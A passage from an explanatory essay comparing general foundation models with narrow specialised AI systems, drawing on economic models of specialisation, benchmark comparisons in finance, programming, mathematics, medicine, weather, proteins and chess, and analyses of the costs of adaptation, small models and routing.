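| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

With separate models, firms would automate the most profitable task first and work slowly down the list, whereas a shared model could take them from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything in a short time. Barnett added that the change might be less sudden than this, because models become general gradually.

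In the first row of the table, the general model costs as much as the narrow one. A firm that can see only one profitable use therefore has no reason to prefer the general model, which is a problem for anyone raising money to train one. The investment makes sense only if the firm expects to use the model for several tasks or to charge others for doing so. Even then, the savings on later tasks may go to customers or competitors instead of the firm that paid for the training.

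Barnett expected only a few firms to be able to afford the best foundation models. He thought a developer that trained its model with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have almost no market share. But like harsimony, he expected developers to shrink models for tasks such as translation, because a large general model costs more to run. A system that ran a company would need much broader abilities, and making it narrower might not save enough to be worthwhile.

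Commenters disagreed about how far this would go. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, thought that AI was moving away from Drexler's picture and towards a single system. He argued that the copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and largely the same values, and that three big laboratories were building three big models instead of selling modular services to one another. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a limited service and that cost could lead developers to specialise later. He compared GPT-4 to human assistants, who can be highly general even though the economy divides up its work. Both accepted that general training came first, but they disagreed about what people would build from foundation models.

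Another commenter recalled Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole collection of services housed on one floor of DeepMind's building. Barnett agreed that Drexler's account allowed for this and presented his post as an update, not a refutation. Drexler has since made a similar adjustment. He wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that language models showed how one general technology could provide many different ones.

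Relying on a few foundation models also carries a risk, since a fault in a model that 50 products share may appear in all 50. Commenters on Barnett's post noted that spare systems protect against failure only if they don't all fail together. A bank that wants one model to check another's work might therefore pay for a second from a different developer, even if the second is slightly worse. This is a reason for using different models, though both could be general.

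### Why people specialise

One AI system can learn so many things, yet people specialize. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, explain why with a model they first published in 1992. Its workers start out identical but come to differ because skills take time to learn, and someone who uses a skill all day gains more from learning it than someone who uses it for ten minutes.

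In their main example, a worker's output on a task is proportional to T^(1+θ), where T is the time she spends on the task, including learning it, and θ measures how much the learning helps. If θ is 0.5, she produces the most by spending a third of T on learning. Doubling T then gives her 2.8 times the output.

A team of n people can divide the tasks so that each person does fewer of them. Output per person is then B = A × H^γ × n^θ. Here H is general knowledge, γ is how much that knowledge helps people learn particular skills, and A is a constant. But larger teams also have higher coordination costs per person, C(n). People misunderstand one another, avoid work when others will share the loss, or hold up a project to demand better terms. What remains for each person is

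y = B(H, n) − C(n)

A team is the best size when making it slightly larger would raise B and C by the same amount. Suppose B is 20√n and C is n for a team of n people. Someone working alone nets 19. The best team has 100 people, who net 100 each. If coordination costs fall by half, the best team grows to 400 people, who net 200 each. Adam Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on the division of labour, whereas Becker and Murphy think coordination costs are more often the limit today.

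Their example of children's doctors is close to the situation of a customer with a vague problem and 1,000 narrow AI systems to choose from. Doctors would know more about each disease if they each treated only one, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists and compare the answers. Most paediatricians therefore treat a wide range of illnesses, while liver disease and cancer, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat, have their own specialists.

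The comparison with people fails for learning, because each copy of a trained model starts with all the model's skills. If copies gain nothing by dividing up tasks, B no longer rises with n. Becker and Murphy note that a team of one is then best, as long as coordination costs rise with team size. The case for general systems is strongest here, because specialised AI systems would still have coordination costs but lose the main benefit of specialisation.

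*Your Left Brain* goes further, arguing that much of economic life exists because people cannot share the contents of their minds. Workers negotiate, teach and sign contracts, whereas one AI could pass a skill to another by copying the relevant parameters. Commenters were less sure. A model that works for a law firm needs that firm's files, and it can hold only a limited amount of such material at once. If copies keep learning on the job by changing their parameters, they may diverge too much to exchange what they have learned. The essay's author replied that most of a worker's competence is common to the profession, with only a small part specific to the employer. If that is wrong, copies of one model will still benefit from specializing in different jobs.

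AI also avoids some drawbacks of specialisation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that people who repeat one small task become bored and lose motivation, which is an old argument against dividing human work too finely. Software doesn't have this problem. Copies of an AI system that belong to one company may also have less reason than employees to avoid work or demand better terms.

Becker and Murphy's model also predicts that more general knowledge leads to more specialisation, because it makes particular skills easier to learn. In the example above, doubling the 20 in the formula for B raises the best team size from 100 to 400. Becker and Murphy suggest that no more than 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States when they were writing. Better foundation models could have a similar effect. If they make fine-tuning more productive,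 a larger number of narrow products will be worth building, each dependent on a general model.

### Coordination between AI systems

Coordination can reduce performance for AI too. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. An agent is a language model that can take a series of actions, such as searching the web or running a program. Every arrangement had the same computing budget. On financial analysis, where a coordinator could divide up the work, a team scored 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step depended on the last, teams scored 39% to 70% lower.

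Each agent in a team has a smaller share of the computing and must condense its findings into messages. Adding agents tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Teams whose members worked separately and pooled their results amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked the work. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that such losses should be expected, because passing information through a message can lose some of it but cannot add any. They found that, with equal budgets, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

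Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss more directly in *The Collaboration Tax*. They gave 11 models puzzles that one model could usually solve alone, then split each puzzle's information between two copies of the model. The weakest models' success rate fell by about half. Many pairs failed because a copy invented facts, did not ask its partner for missing information, did not combine the two halves, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions aimed at these four failures recovered about 38% of the loss.

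The agents in these experiments ran on general models, so the results measure the losses from coordination but not any gains from narrow training. A team of narrowly trained agents might be skilled enough to make up for the information lost in coordination.

The best reply to the case for general systems is that AI may make narrow systems easy to build and coordinate. Garfinkel raised this possibility himself, and some of the evidence supports it. Sun and colleagues found that more capable models lost less performance when they had to work together. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), teams of small agents were about as accurate as much larger single models. One team using an 8-billion-parameter model took 7.9 seconds per question, while a single 32-billion-parameter agent took 32.9 seconds.

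If AI could build and test a narrow system in an hour for $20, the firm with 200 possible tasks could wait to build each system until its task came up. Customers wouldn't need to know which system to ask for, because a coordinator could choose. In Becker and Murphy's terms, a fall in C would make a larger team of systems worthwhile if specialising still brought some gain. That gain could come from small models that cost less to run or perform better in one subject.

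But the system that designed the narrow ones and chose between them would have to understand almost any request. A company could keep that system in-house and sell only narrow products, but it would still have paid to develop general AI.

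## How narrow and general systems perform on the same tasks

Developers make narrow systems in several ways. Some train a model from scratch on data from one field. Others fine-tune a general model, or leave it unchanged and add instructions, search tools and programs that choose among its answers. If a narrow system of this last kind scores higher than the same general model without the additions, the gain comes from the added engineering rather than from narrow training.

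### Finance

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, trained BloombergGPT from scratch and announced it in March 2023. The model had 50 billion parameters, and about half of its training text came from financial documents the company had collected over decades. It did much better on financial tasks than the models Bloomberg compared it with, but these did not include GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the announcement.

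*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT in May 2023. On questions about company reports that required some arithmetic, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at finding the names of people and companies in financial documents, scoring about 61 out of 100 to GPT-4's 57. A far simpler program trained only to find such names scored about 83.

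GPT-4 was almost certainly trained with much more computing power, though OpenAI has never published the amount. The result therefore doesn't separate the effects of broad training and size. The test questions were also public, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the answers in training.

### Competitive programming

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve difficult puzzles, and a computer marks the programs by running them. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system the company specialised for these contests with a later general model.

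OpenAI built the specialised system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The company trained its general reasoning model, o1, further on hard programming problems, and engineers then designed a way to choose among the model's answers. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs and ran them on test inputs that it had also written. It grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

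OpenAI measured what each step added by simulating contests on the website Codeforces, which rates programmers much as chess federations rate players.

| System | Rating | Share of competitors it beat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general model without long reasoning | 808 | 11% |
| o1, a general reasoning model | 1673 | 89% |
| o1 with further training on programming | 1807 | 93% |
| The same, rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
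| o1-ioi, with the full selection method | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, a later general reasoning model | 2724 | 99.8% |

Further training added 134 points to o1-ioi's Codeforces rating, and the selection tools added 407. The general model o3 was rated 510 points higher than o1-ioi without a hand-designed selection method for Codeforces.

At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. It had often written a good program but not selected it for submission. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, and o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions, using a very simple rule to choose among about 1,000 attempts per problem. During training, o3 had learned to check a fast program against a slower but reliable one, which replaced part of what the engineers' selection tools did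 for o1-ioi.

The olympiad took place in September 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 in December, so the specialised system's lead lasted about three months. The olympiad took place after the end of o3's training data, and OpenAI searched that data for leaked problems and found none. OpenAI used far more computing to train o3 than o1, and although o3 made fewer attempts, each may have used more computing. OpenAI also built both systems and had a commercial interest in o3. It did not report how much the same fine-tuning would have improved o3, which would have been a better test of specialisation.

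Selection tools can still help a weaker general model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, put a similar system around OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model wrote many programs, and the system grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups. Together they reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems.

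### Mathematics

In mathematics, the specialised system kept its lead for longer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind (2024) says the system combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the method its earlier programs used to learn chess and Go through self-play. AlphaProof trained on millions of formal problems and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. Although it began with broad training, nearly all its skill at proofs came from this specialised training.

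At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The systems took up to three days to solve some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. They also had help from people, who translated the problems into formal language for them.

A year later, a version of Google's Gemini called Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both reached the gold standard, according to the essay *AlphaProof at the IMO*. Each scored 35 points within the students' time limits, and neither needed the problems translated out of ordinary language. The problems change every year, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the previous year's 28.

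Google gave Deep Think extra training in mathematical reasoning and some advice on olympiad problems, so it was not a purely general system. OpenAI described its model as general but arranged its own marking, while the olympiad's officials marked Deep Think's answers.

AlphaProof still has one advantage, because Lean checks its proofs automatically. When a language model argues in ordinary prose, somebody has to read the argument to check it, a difficulty that Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) mentions. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the full account of AlphaProof, appeared in *Nature* four months after general models had passed AlphaProof's olympiad score.

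In January 2026, a general AI system and a specialised one together solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems, number 728 in a public list, about when one product of factorials divides another. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, a write-up by Nat Sothanaphan, identifies them as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem prover from the start-up Harmonic. The final result was a Lean proof. AI has since solved much more famous problems, often with unreleased models whose training outsiders cannot examine.

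### Medicine

Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned on medical material, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam in May 2023. Six months later, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 without fine-tuning it on medical material. They showed it similar questions with worked answers, asked it each question several times with the options in a different order, and took the most common answer.

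Exam questions are a poor guide to daily practice. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) found no conclusive evidence from clinics that medically trained models consistently beat general ones. *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark designed to exclude leaked questions, ranked the general models o3 and GPT-5 highest in February 2026. Medical models such as Lingshu-32B had improved but were still clearly behind senior doctors. Lingshu has 32 billion parameters and is probably much smaller than GPT-5, so size may again explain part of the gap between the two models.

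Many doctors now use commercial tools built for them. The best known is OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature. The company estimates that 40% of American physicians use it. Two studies in June 2026 compared it with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

In a *Nature Medicine* study, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, compared general models with the medical tools OpenEvidence and Expert AI, which is made by the medical reference publisher UpToDate. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and Expert AI 88.4%. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and Expert AI 61.3%. General models also did better on real questions from doctors.

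Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked doctors to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The doctors preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. On accuracy, they preferred it to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and saw no difference in the rest.

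| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Real questions from doctors | 100, from a workplace version of ChatGPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Doctors who judged the answers | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| How they judged | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers |
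| Better on real questions | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the real questions came from users of one kind of system, and a system of that kind won. Doctors may take different problems to different tools, and each tool may suit the problems it usually gets. Adam Rodman, a physician who took part in neither study, says in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that he uses OpenEvidence to look up things like drug doses but takes tricky cases to a general model.

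That cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies also disagreed when both used HealthBench questions. Oermann and colleagues had a panel of AI models mark the HealthBench answers, while Feng and colleagues had doctors compare them. OpenAI created HealthBench and had published it a year earlier, so general models may have benefited from seeing it in training. Peer reviewers raised that problem, and Oermann's team added the 100 real questions in response.

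OpenEvidence called for a retraction, saying the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had earlier asked for access to its software to build a competing tool. Oermann said they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results. Feng's study also has a conflict of interest. Its authors do not work for OpenEvidence, but the company sent out the survey and paid the doctors. Only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it contacted finished the survey, and just over half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers, but by a smaller margin.

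The general models might have done better with more careful instructions, since Feng and colleagues gave them little beyond the question and access to web search. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. OpenEvidence seems to have a real advantage on the questions its own users ask. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

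### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO got 83% right, while general physicians got 36% with reference materials and 22% without, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026). The doctors worked alone, although patients like these would normally see specialists or a team.

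MAI-DxO is a general model with tools around it, although it looks like a narrow system because it offers only diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier account of the system, explain that it runs on an ordinary general model. Microsoft did no medical training for it. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. The model plays five doctors in turn. One ranks the likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to wasteful spending and a fifth checks for mistakes.

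The result against doctors is therefore little evidence about narrow versus general AI. A more relevant comparison is between a general model used with MAI-DxO and the same model given a short, simple prompt. The table's figures for o3 come from the 2025 account. The others come from the *Science* study, as reported by Сизов (2026) in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*.

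| General model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | almost 69% |
| o3 | 79% | 80% to 86%, depending on the settings |
| GPT-5 | 79% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

The choice of model mattered more than the tools did. Gemini 2.5 Flash with MAI-DxO scored lower than GPT-5 without it. The tools hardly affected accuracy on more typical emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without them.

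GPT-5.5 did worse alone than the older GPT-5. The simple prompt told the models how to request tests and ask questions but gave almost no advice on how to reach a diagnosis. It may have suited GPT-5.5 badly. If so, a better prompt could recover some of the 15 points that MAI-DxO seemed to add. With o3, the clearest gain was lower spending. One version of MAI-DxO was about as accurate as o3 alone but ordered $2,397 of visits and tests per case instead of $7,850.

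GPT-5.5's training data may also include some of the diagnoses, because the journal published the cases between 2017 and 2025 and the model came out in April 2026. That would exaggerate the model's advantage over doctors, but it would probably raise its scores both with and without the tools.

Microsoft is training a medical foundation model with the Mayo Clinic and plans to release it in 2027. Comparing that model with a general one of similar size would be a much better test of medical training than MAI-DxO.

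### Fields where purpose-built systems lead

General models have not overtaken narrow systems on every task. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2023, has only 37 million parameters. The company trained it from scratch on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the next six hours, then repeats this to build a ten-day forecast. It was more accurate than the leading European physics simulation on 90% of 1,380 measures. In 2024, its successor GenCast beat the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' set of 50 parallel forecasts on 97% of measures.

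Those tests compared two kinds of narrow system, since the physics simulations also only forecast weather. A language model could hardly take part, because GraphCast predicts 227 quantities at each of about a million points around the world, or some 236 million numbers for every six hours. A chatbot that gives a forecast normally looks up what a weather model has produced. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, is broader than GraphCast. Its developers trained it on many kinds of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone paths, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as translation.

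AlphaFold 2 won an international test of predicting protein shapes in 2020. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about the width of an atom, roughly a third of the next-best entrant's. Google DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 known structures. The closest thing to a direct test of a general model is a 2024 study in which Alexander Ille and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write out the positions of atoms. GPT-4 managed single amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and a short spiral of them, while AlphaFold handles chains of hundreds. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the task still requires thousands of precise coordinates, and a newer general system can get them by running AlphaFold.

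More general training has made protein structure prediction faster. Meta's ESMFold, described in 2023, first learned from millions of protein sequences without their structures, much as a language model learns from text. It was up to 60 times as fast as AlphaFold 2 but less accurate, particularly on unusual proteins.

Chess programs have a larger lead. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle website held a chess tournament for general models, and OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0. Magnus Carlsen, commenting on the games, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200. Stockfish, a free chess program, has a rating of around 3,600. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 2,400 points lower can expect to score about one point in a million games. This is only a rough measure of the gap at the time, because the two ratings come from different scales. General models have improved since then.

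General models' weakness at chess does not come from their basic design, the transformer, which can play well when trained only on chess. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers trained one on ten million games that Stockfish had analysed. It had 270 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier language model, and could not search through future moves, yet it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people.

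The fourth field is prediction from tables, such as estimating from a bank's records which borrowers will fail to repay. For years the best methods have usually been collections of decision trees, which sort cases by applying simple tests to the columns. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables, outperformed these tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN works on tables about many subjects, but it is a narrow system because it only makes predictions from tables.

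Language models can predict more accurately than specialised methods when a table is very small. In 2024, Josh Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama 3 on a huge collection of tables. With one to 32 example rows, their model was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost, a popular tree-based program, or an earlier version of TabPFN. It could use the column headings, and a heading such as "blood pressure" can help a language model make a sensible guess before it has any data. With thousands of rows, the specialised methods can learn the pattern directly, and the headings add much less.

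### What these fields have in common

Developers in all four fields have plenty of data in a regular form. Weather agencies have decades of measurements, biologists have a shared archive of protein structures, and chess programs can generate as many games as needed by playing against themselves. TabPFN's developers generated their own tables. Broad training therefore adds less in these fields, as in Ben Garfinkel's example of the trillion sonnets.

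They also have a clear measure of success, such as whether the storm arrived or the borrower repaid the loan. A developer can train a system directly on such results. But programs and formal proofs are just as easy to check, and general models did very well at both. Automatic checking helps anyone who trains a system by trial and error, including the developers of general models.

The form of the inputs separates the two groups of tasks better. Programs, mathematical arguments and doctors' questions are all text, and general models are trained on enormous amounts of text. Weather grids and protein coordinates are long lists of numbers whose meaning depends on their position in space. Chess is the exception, because millions of games are recorded in a simple text notation but chess programs still have the advantage. They calculate exactly, and Stockfish can examine millions of positions a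 second, which a language model cannot do.

GraphCast and the chess transformer are tiny beside a frontier model, so more computing does not explain their leads, whereas BloombergGPT lost to a model that probably cost much more to train. This makes the narrow wins in weather and chess more impressive, but it doesn't prove that a general model could never match them. As far as is publicly known, no developer has trained a frontier model on 39 years of weather grids as thoroughly as on text, and few customers would notice if one did. A general assistant that can run GraphCast or Stockfish gives its user the same forecast or move.

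### How long the leads lasted

Within a year, counting from the month of each announcement or contest, general models overtook most of the narrow systems that worked with text. The table includes AlphaCode 2, a version of Gemini that Google DeepMind fine-tuned for programming contests. It did better than about 85% of competitors.

| Task | Narrow system | General system that passed it | Length of lead |
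|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company reports | BloombergGPT, March 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | None |
| Medical licensing questions | Med-PaLM 2, May 2023 | GPT-4 with elaborate prompts, November 2023 | 6 months |
| Programming contests | AlphaCode 2, December 2023 | o1, September 2024 | 9 months |
| Programming contests | o1-ioi, September 2024 | o3, December 2024 | 3 months |
| Mathematical olympiad | AlphaProof and its geometry partner, July 2024 | Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model, July 2025 | At most 12 months |

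These periods are approximate. The olympiad takes place once a year, so a general model might have outperformed AlphaProof earlier without anyone noticing, and laboratories have models for months before they announce them. The newer, general system also usually had newer methods and more computing power, so its better results partly reflect progress across the whole field. A developer who had repeated the specialist training on the newer model might have regained the lead.

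Developers published most of these results about their own systems. They had reason to choose tests on which their newest product did well, and less reason to report that a cheap narrow system had beaten it. One such system is the simple program that found names better than GPT-4 did, and there may be many more for tasks that nobody has thought worth a paper.

Narrow systems have kept their leads much longer outside text. AlphaFold's lead is six years old, although newer versions and rival protein models have replaced the original. General models have never overtaken chess programs. In medicine, which kind of system does better still depends on whose questions the researchers use. Clinical tools built around a general model can also renew a lead by switching to a newer model, which BloombergGPT could not do. Microsoft, for example, moved MAI-DxO from o3 to GPT-5 and then GPT-5.5.

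## What each kind of system costs, and what firms buy and fund

A narrow system that scores slightly lower than a general one can still be more profitable if it costs much less. A developer with several tasks to automate can build a separate narrow system for each, use one general model for all of them, or adapt a shared general model to each task. The cheapest choice depends on how many tasks there are and how often each is done.

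### A break-even rule

Matthew Barnett's comparison of separate and shared models counted only the cost of development. A fuller rule adds the cost of use. Suppose there are n tasks, and users make v requests for each over the system's life. The total costs are:

- n(D + vs) for separate narrow systems
- F + nvg for one general model used as it is
- F + n(a + vs) for one general model adapted to each task

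D is the cost of developing one narrow system from scratch, F the cost of developing the general model, and a the cost of adapting it to one task. Answering a request costs g with the general model and s with a small specialised one. The rule assumes that developers distil the general model into small ones when they adapt it, so an adapted model costs no more to run than one built from scratch.

Adapting the general model is cheaper than using it unchanged if v > a/(g − s), because the savings on requests then exceed the cost of adapting. Adapting is cheaper than building from scratch if n > F/(D − a), because enough tasks then share the cost of the general model.

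*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses illustrative prices typical of September 2026. At those prices, a 600-token request with a 400-token answer costs 1.5 cents on a frontier model and 0.06 cents on a small one. The table combines these prices with invented development costs: $1 billion for the general model, $20 million for each narrow system and $100,000 for each adaptation.

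| Tasks | Requests per task | Separate narrow systems | General model as it is | General model adapted to each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | $200 million | $1,000 million | $1,001 million |
| 10 | 1 billion | $206 million | $1,150 million | $1,007 million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | $20,001 million | $1,015 million | $1,101 million |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | $20,600 million | $16,000 million | $1,700 million |

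With ten tasks, separate narrow systems are by far the cheapest option at either volume. With a thousand tasks, using the general model unchanged is cheapest at low volume, and adapting it is cheapest at high volume. On these figures, adapting the general model costs less than building narrow systems from scratch once there are 51 tasks, and less than using it unchanged once volume reaches about 7 million requests per task.

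Real tasks differ in volume, so a mixture is often best. Suppose ten of the thousand tasks get a billion requests each and the other 990 get a million each. Excluding the $1 billion for the general model, using that model unchanged for everything would cost $165 million, and adapting it to every task would cost $107 million. Adapting it only to the ten busiest tasks and using it unchanged for the rest would cost $22 million.

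Development costs also vary widely. Building a simple program, like the one that outperformed GPT-4 at finding names in financial documents, may cost less than adapting a large model. If so, the simple program is cheaper regardless of the number of tasks.

Society has to pay the $1 billion before anyone can adapt the model, but a buyer who rents or downloads it does not pay that directly. For ten tasks at low volume, this buyer would pay $150,000 to rent the general model, about $1 million to adapt it, or $200 million to build from scratch. Building from scratch is the most expensive choice for this buyer in every row of the table. A firm can therefore be right to use a general model even if the model has only ten uses, too few to have justified building it.

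Somebody still has to cover the $1 billion. Spread evenly across requests, it adds $100 to each of the ten million in the first row and a tenth of a cent to each of the trillion in the last row. If users download the model for free, the developer's investors, its other businesses or a government have to bear the cost.

### Small models for routine work

Much of the work that firms give AI agents is repetitive, such as reading thousands of similar messages a day and filling in the same form for each. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA argued that small models are good enough for most of this work and cost much less. They counted a model as small if it could run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person. In 2025, that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

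By their figures, running a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and calculation as running one with 7 billion. Fine-tuning a small model takes a few hours on one chip, or perhaps $10 of computing. Most of a $100,000 budget for adapting a model would therefore go to the people who collect examples and test the result. The researchers suggest recording the requests an agent makes to a large model, removing private information, sorting the requests into recurring tasks and fine-tuning a small model for each task. They recommend using 10,000 to 100,000 examples for fine-tuning.

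Their three case studies estimate that specialised small models could handle 60% of requests from MetaGPT, which imitates the staff of a software company, 40% from Open Operator, which automates office procedures, and 70% from Cradle, which operates other programs by looking at the screen. If all requests currently cost the same and small models cost a twentieth as much, bills would fall by 38% to 67%. The researchers estimated these shares from the kinds of request each agent makes, and did not replace the large models and measure the results.

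NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper cites NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Hymba models as evidence and its Dynamo software as a way to make small models easier to run. It is less clear which conclusion would earn NVIDIA more. Small models need fewer chips per request, but a firm that runs its own may buy chips that stand idle for much of the day. The researchers say the views are their own.

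The best objection to their argument is also based on idle chips, and they accept it as valid. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour whether or not it is busy. Each request costs 0.02 cents if the chip answers 10,000 an hour, but 2 cents if it answers only 100, which is more than the 1.5 cents for a frontier model in the example above. A large developer can keep its chips busy by pooling requests from thousands of customers.

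Several studies have calculated how busy a firm's own hardware has to be:

- *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (2026) put the break-even point for analysing images at eight requests an hour if the alternative was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but 309 if it was an open model that another company hosted cheaply. For text, the figure reached 2,684.
- In one comparison in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a graphics card took 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself at a million tokens a day. At 30 million a day, it would take under ten months.
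- *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) found that a $2,000 card running a small open model could pay for itself within three months of heavy use, though the model performed about 12% worse than GPT-5. Kimi K2, a much larger open model, needed chips costing $240,000.

A cheap model can therefore be an expensive choice for a firm with few requests.

### Sending easy requests to cheap models

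A firm can also use a router, a program that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If the expensive model costs ρ times as much per request, and the router sends it a share φ of the requests, the bill falls by a factor of

R = ρ/(φρ + 1 − φ)

If a router sends 5% of requests to a model that costs 25 times as much as the cheaper one, the bill falls by a factor of 11.4 compared with sending every request to the expensive model. Elbakoury and colleagues show that the saving can be much smaller, because hard requests are often longer. If the router sends 2% of requests to the expensive model, the formula predicts a 17-fold saving. But if those requests are 100 times as long as the others, the bill falls by less than a third.

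The router must also identify hard requests. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the expensive one 99%, and the firm wants 98%. A router that cannot distinguish hard requests from easy ones has to send 89% of all requests to the expensive model, which saves little. An average can also hide serious errors. A medical service that is right 99% of the time might get every question about one kind of drug interaction wrong.

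Measured savings are smaller than the formula's best cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested routers that chose among 13 leading models. The best router cut costs by 31.7% while matching the accuracy of GPT-5, the most accurate single model. Several routers, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did worse than using GPT-5 for everything, although OpenRouter chose from a different set of models. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimated that a perfect router would save 85% on average at equal quality. The two studies used different tests, but the gap suggests that routers could still improve a lot.

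Routing mostly makes general systems cheaper. Customers can still ask for anything, and the cheaper model that requests are routed to is often a small general model, not a specialized one.

### Falling prices

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year across models from April 2024 to November 2025. They attribute a factor of about three to better methods and the rest to cheaper chips and stronger competition.

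Falling prices weaken one reason to specialise. If every price in the break-even example fell tenfold, adapting a model would save only a tenth as much per request, and recovering the $100,000 would take 69 million requests instead of 7 million. A firm that adapts a model only to save money therefore has to recover the cost quickly.

Costs have instead risen for firms that always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and wrote more text while reasoning. These firms can probably now save more by sending simple work to cheaper models. Open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models mostly led on accuracy.

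### What customers pay for

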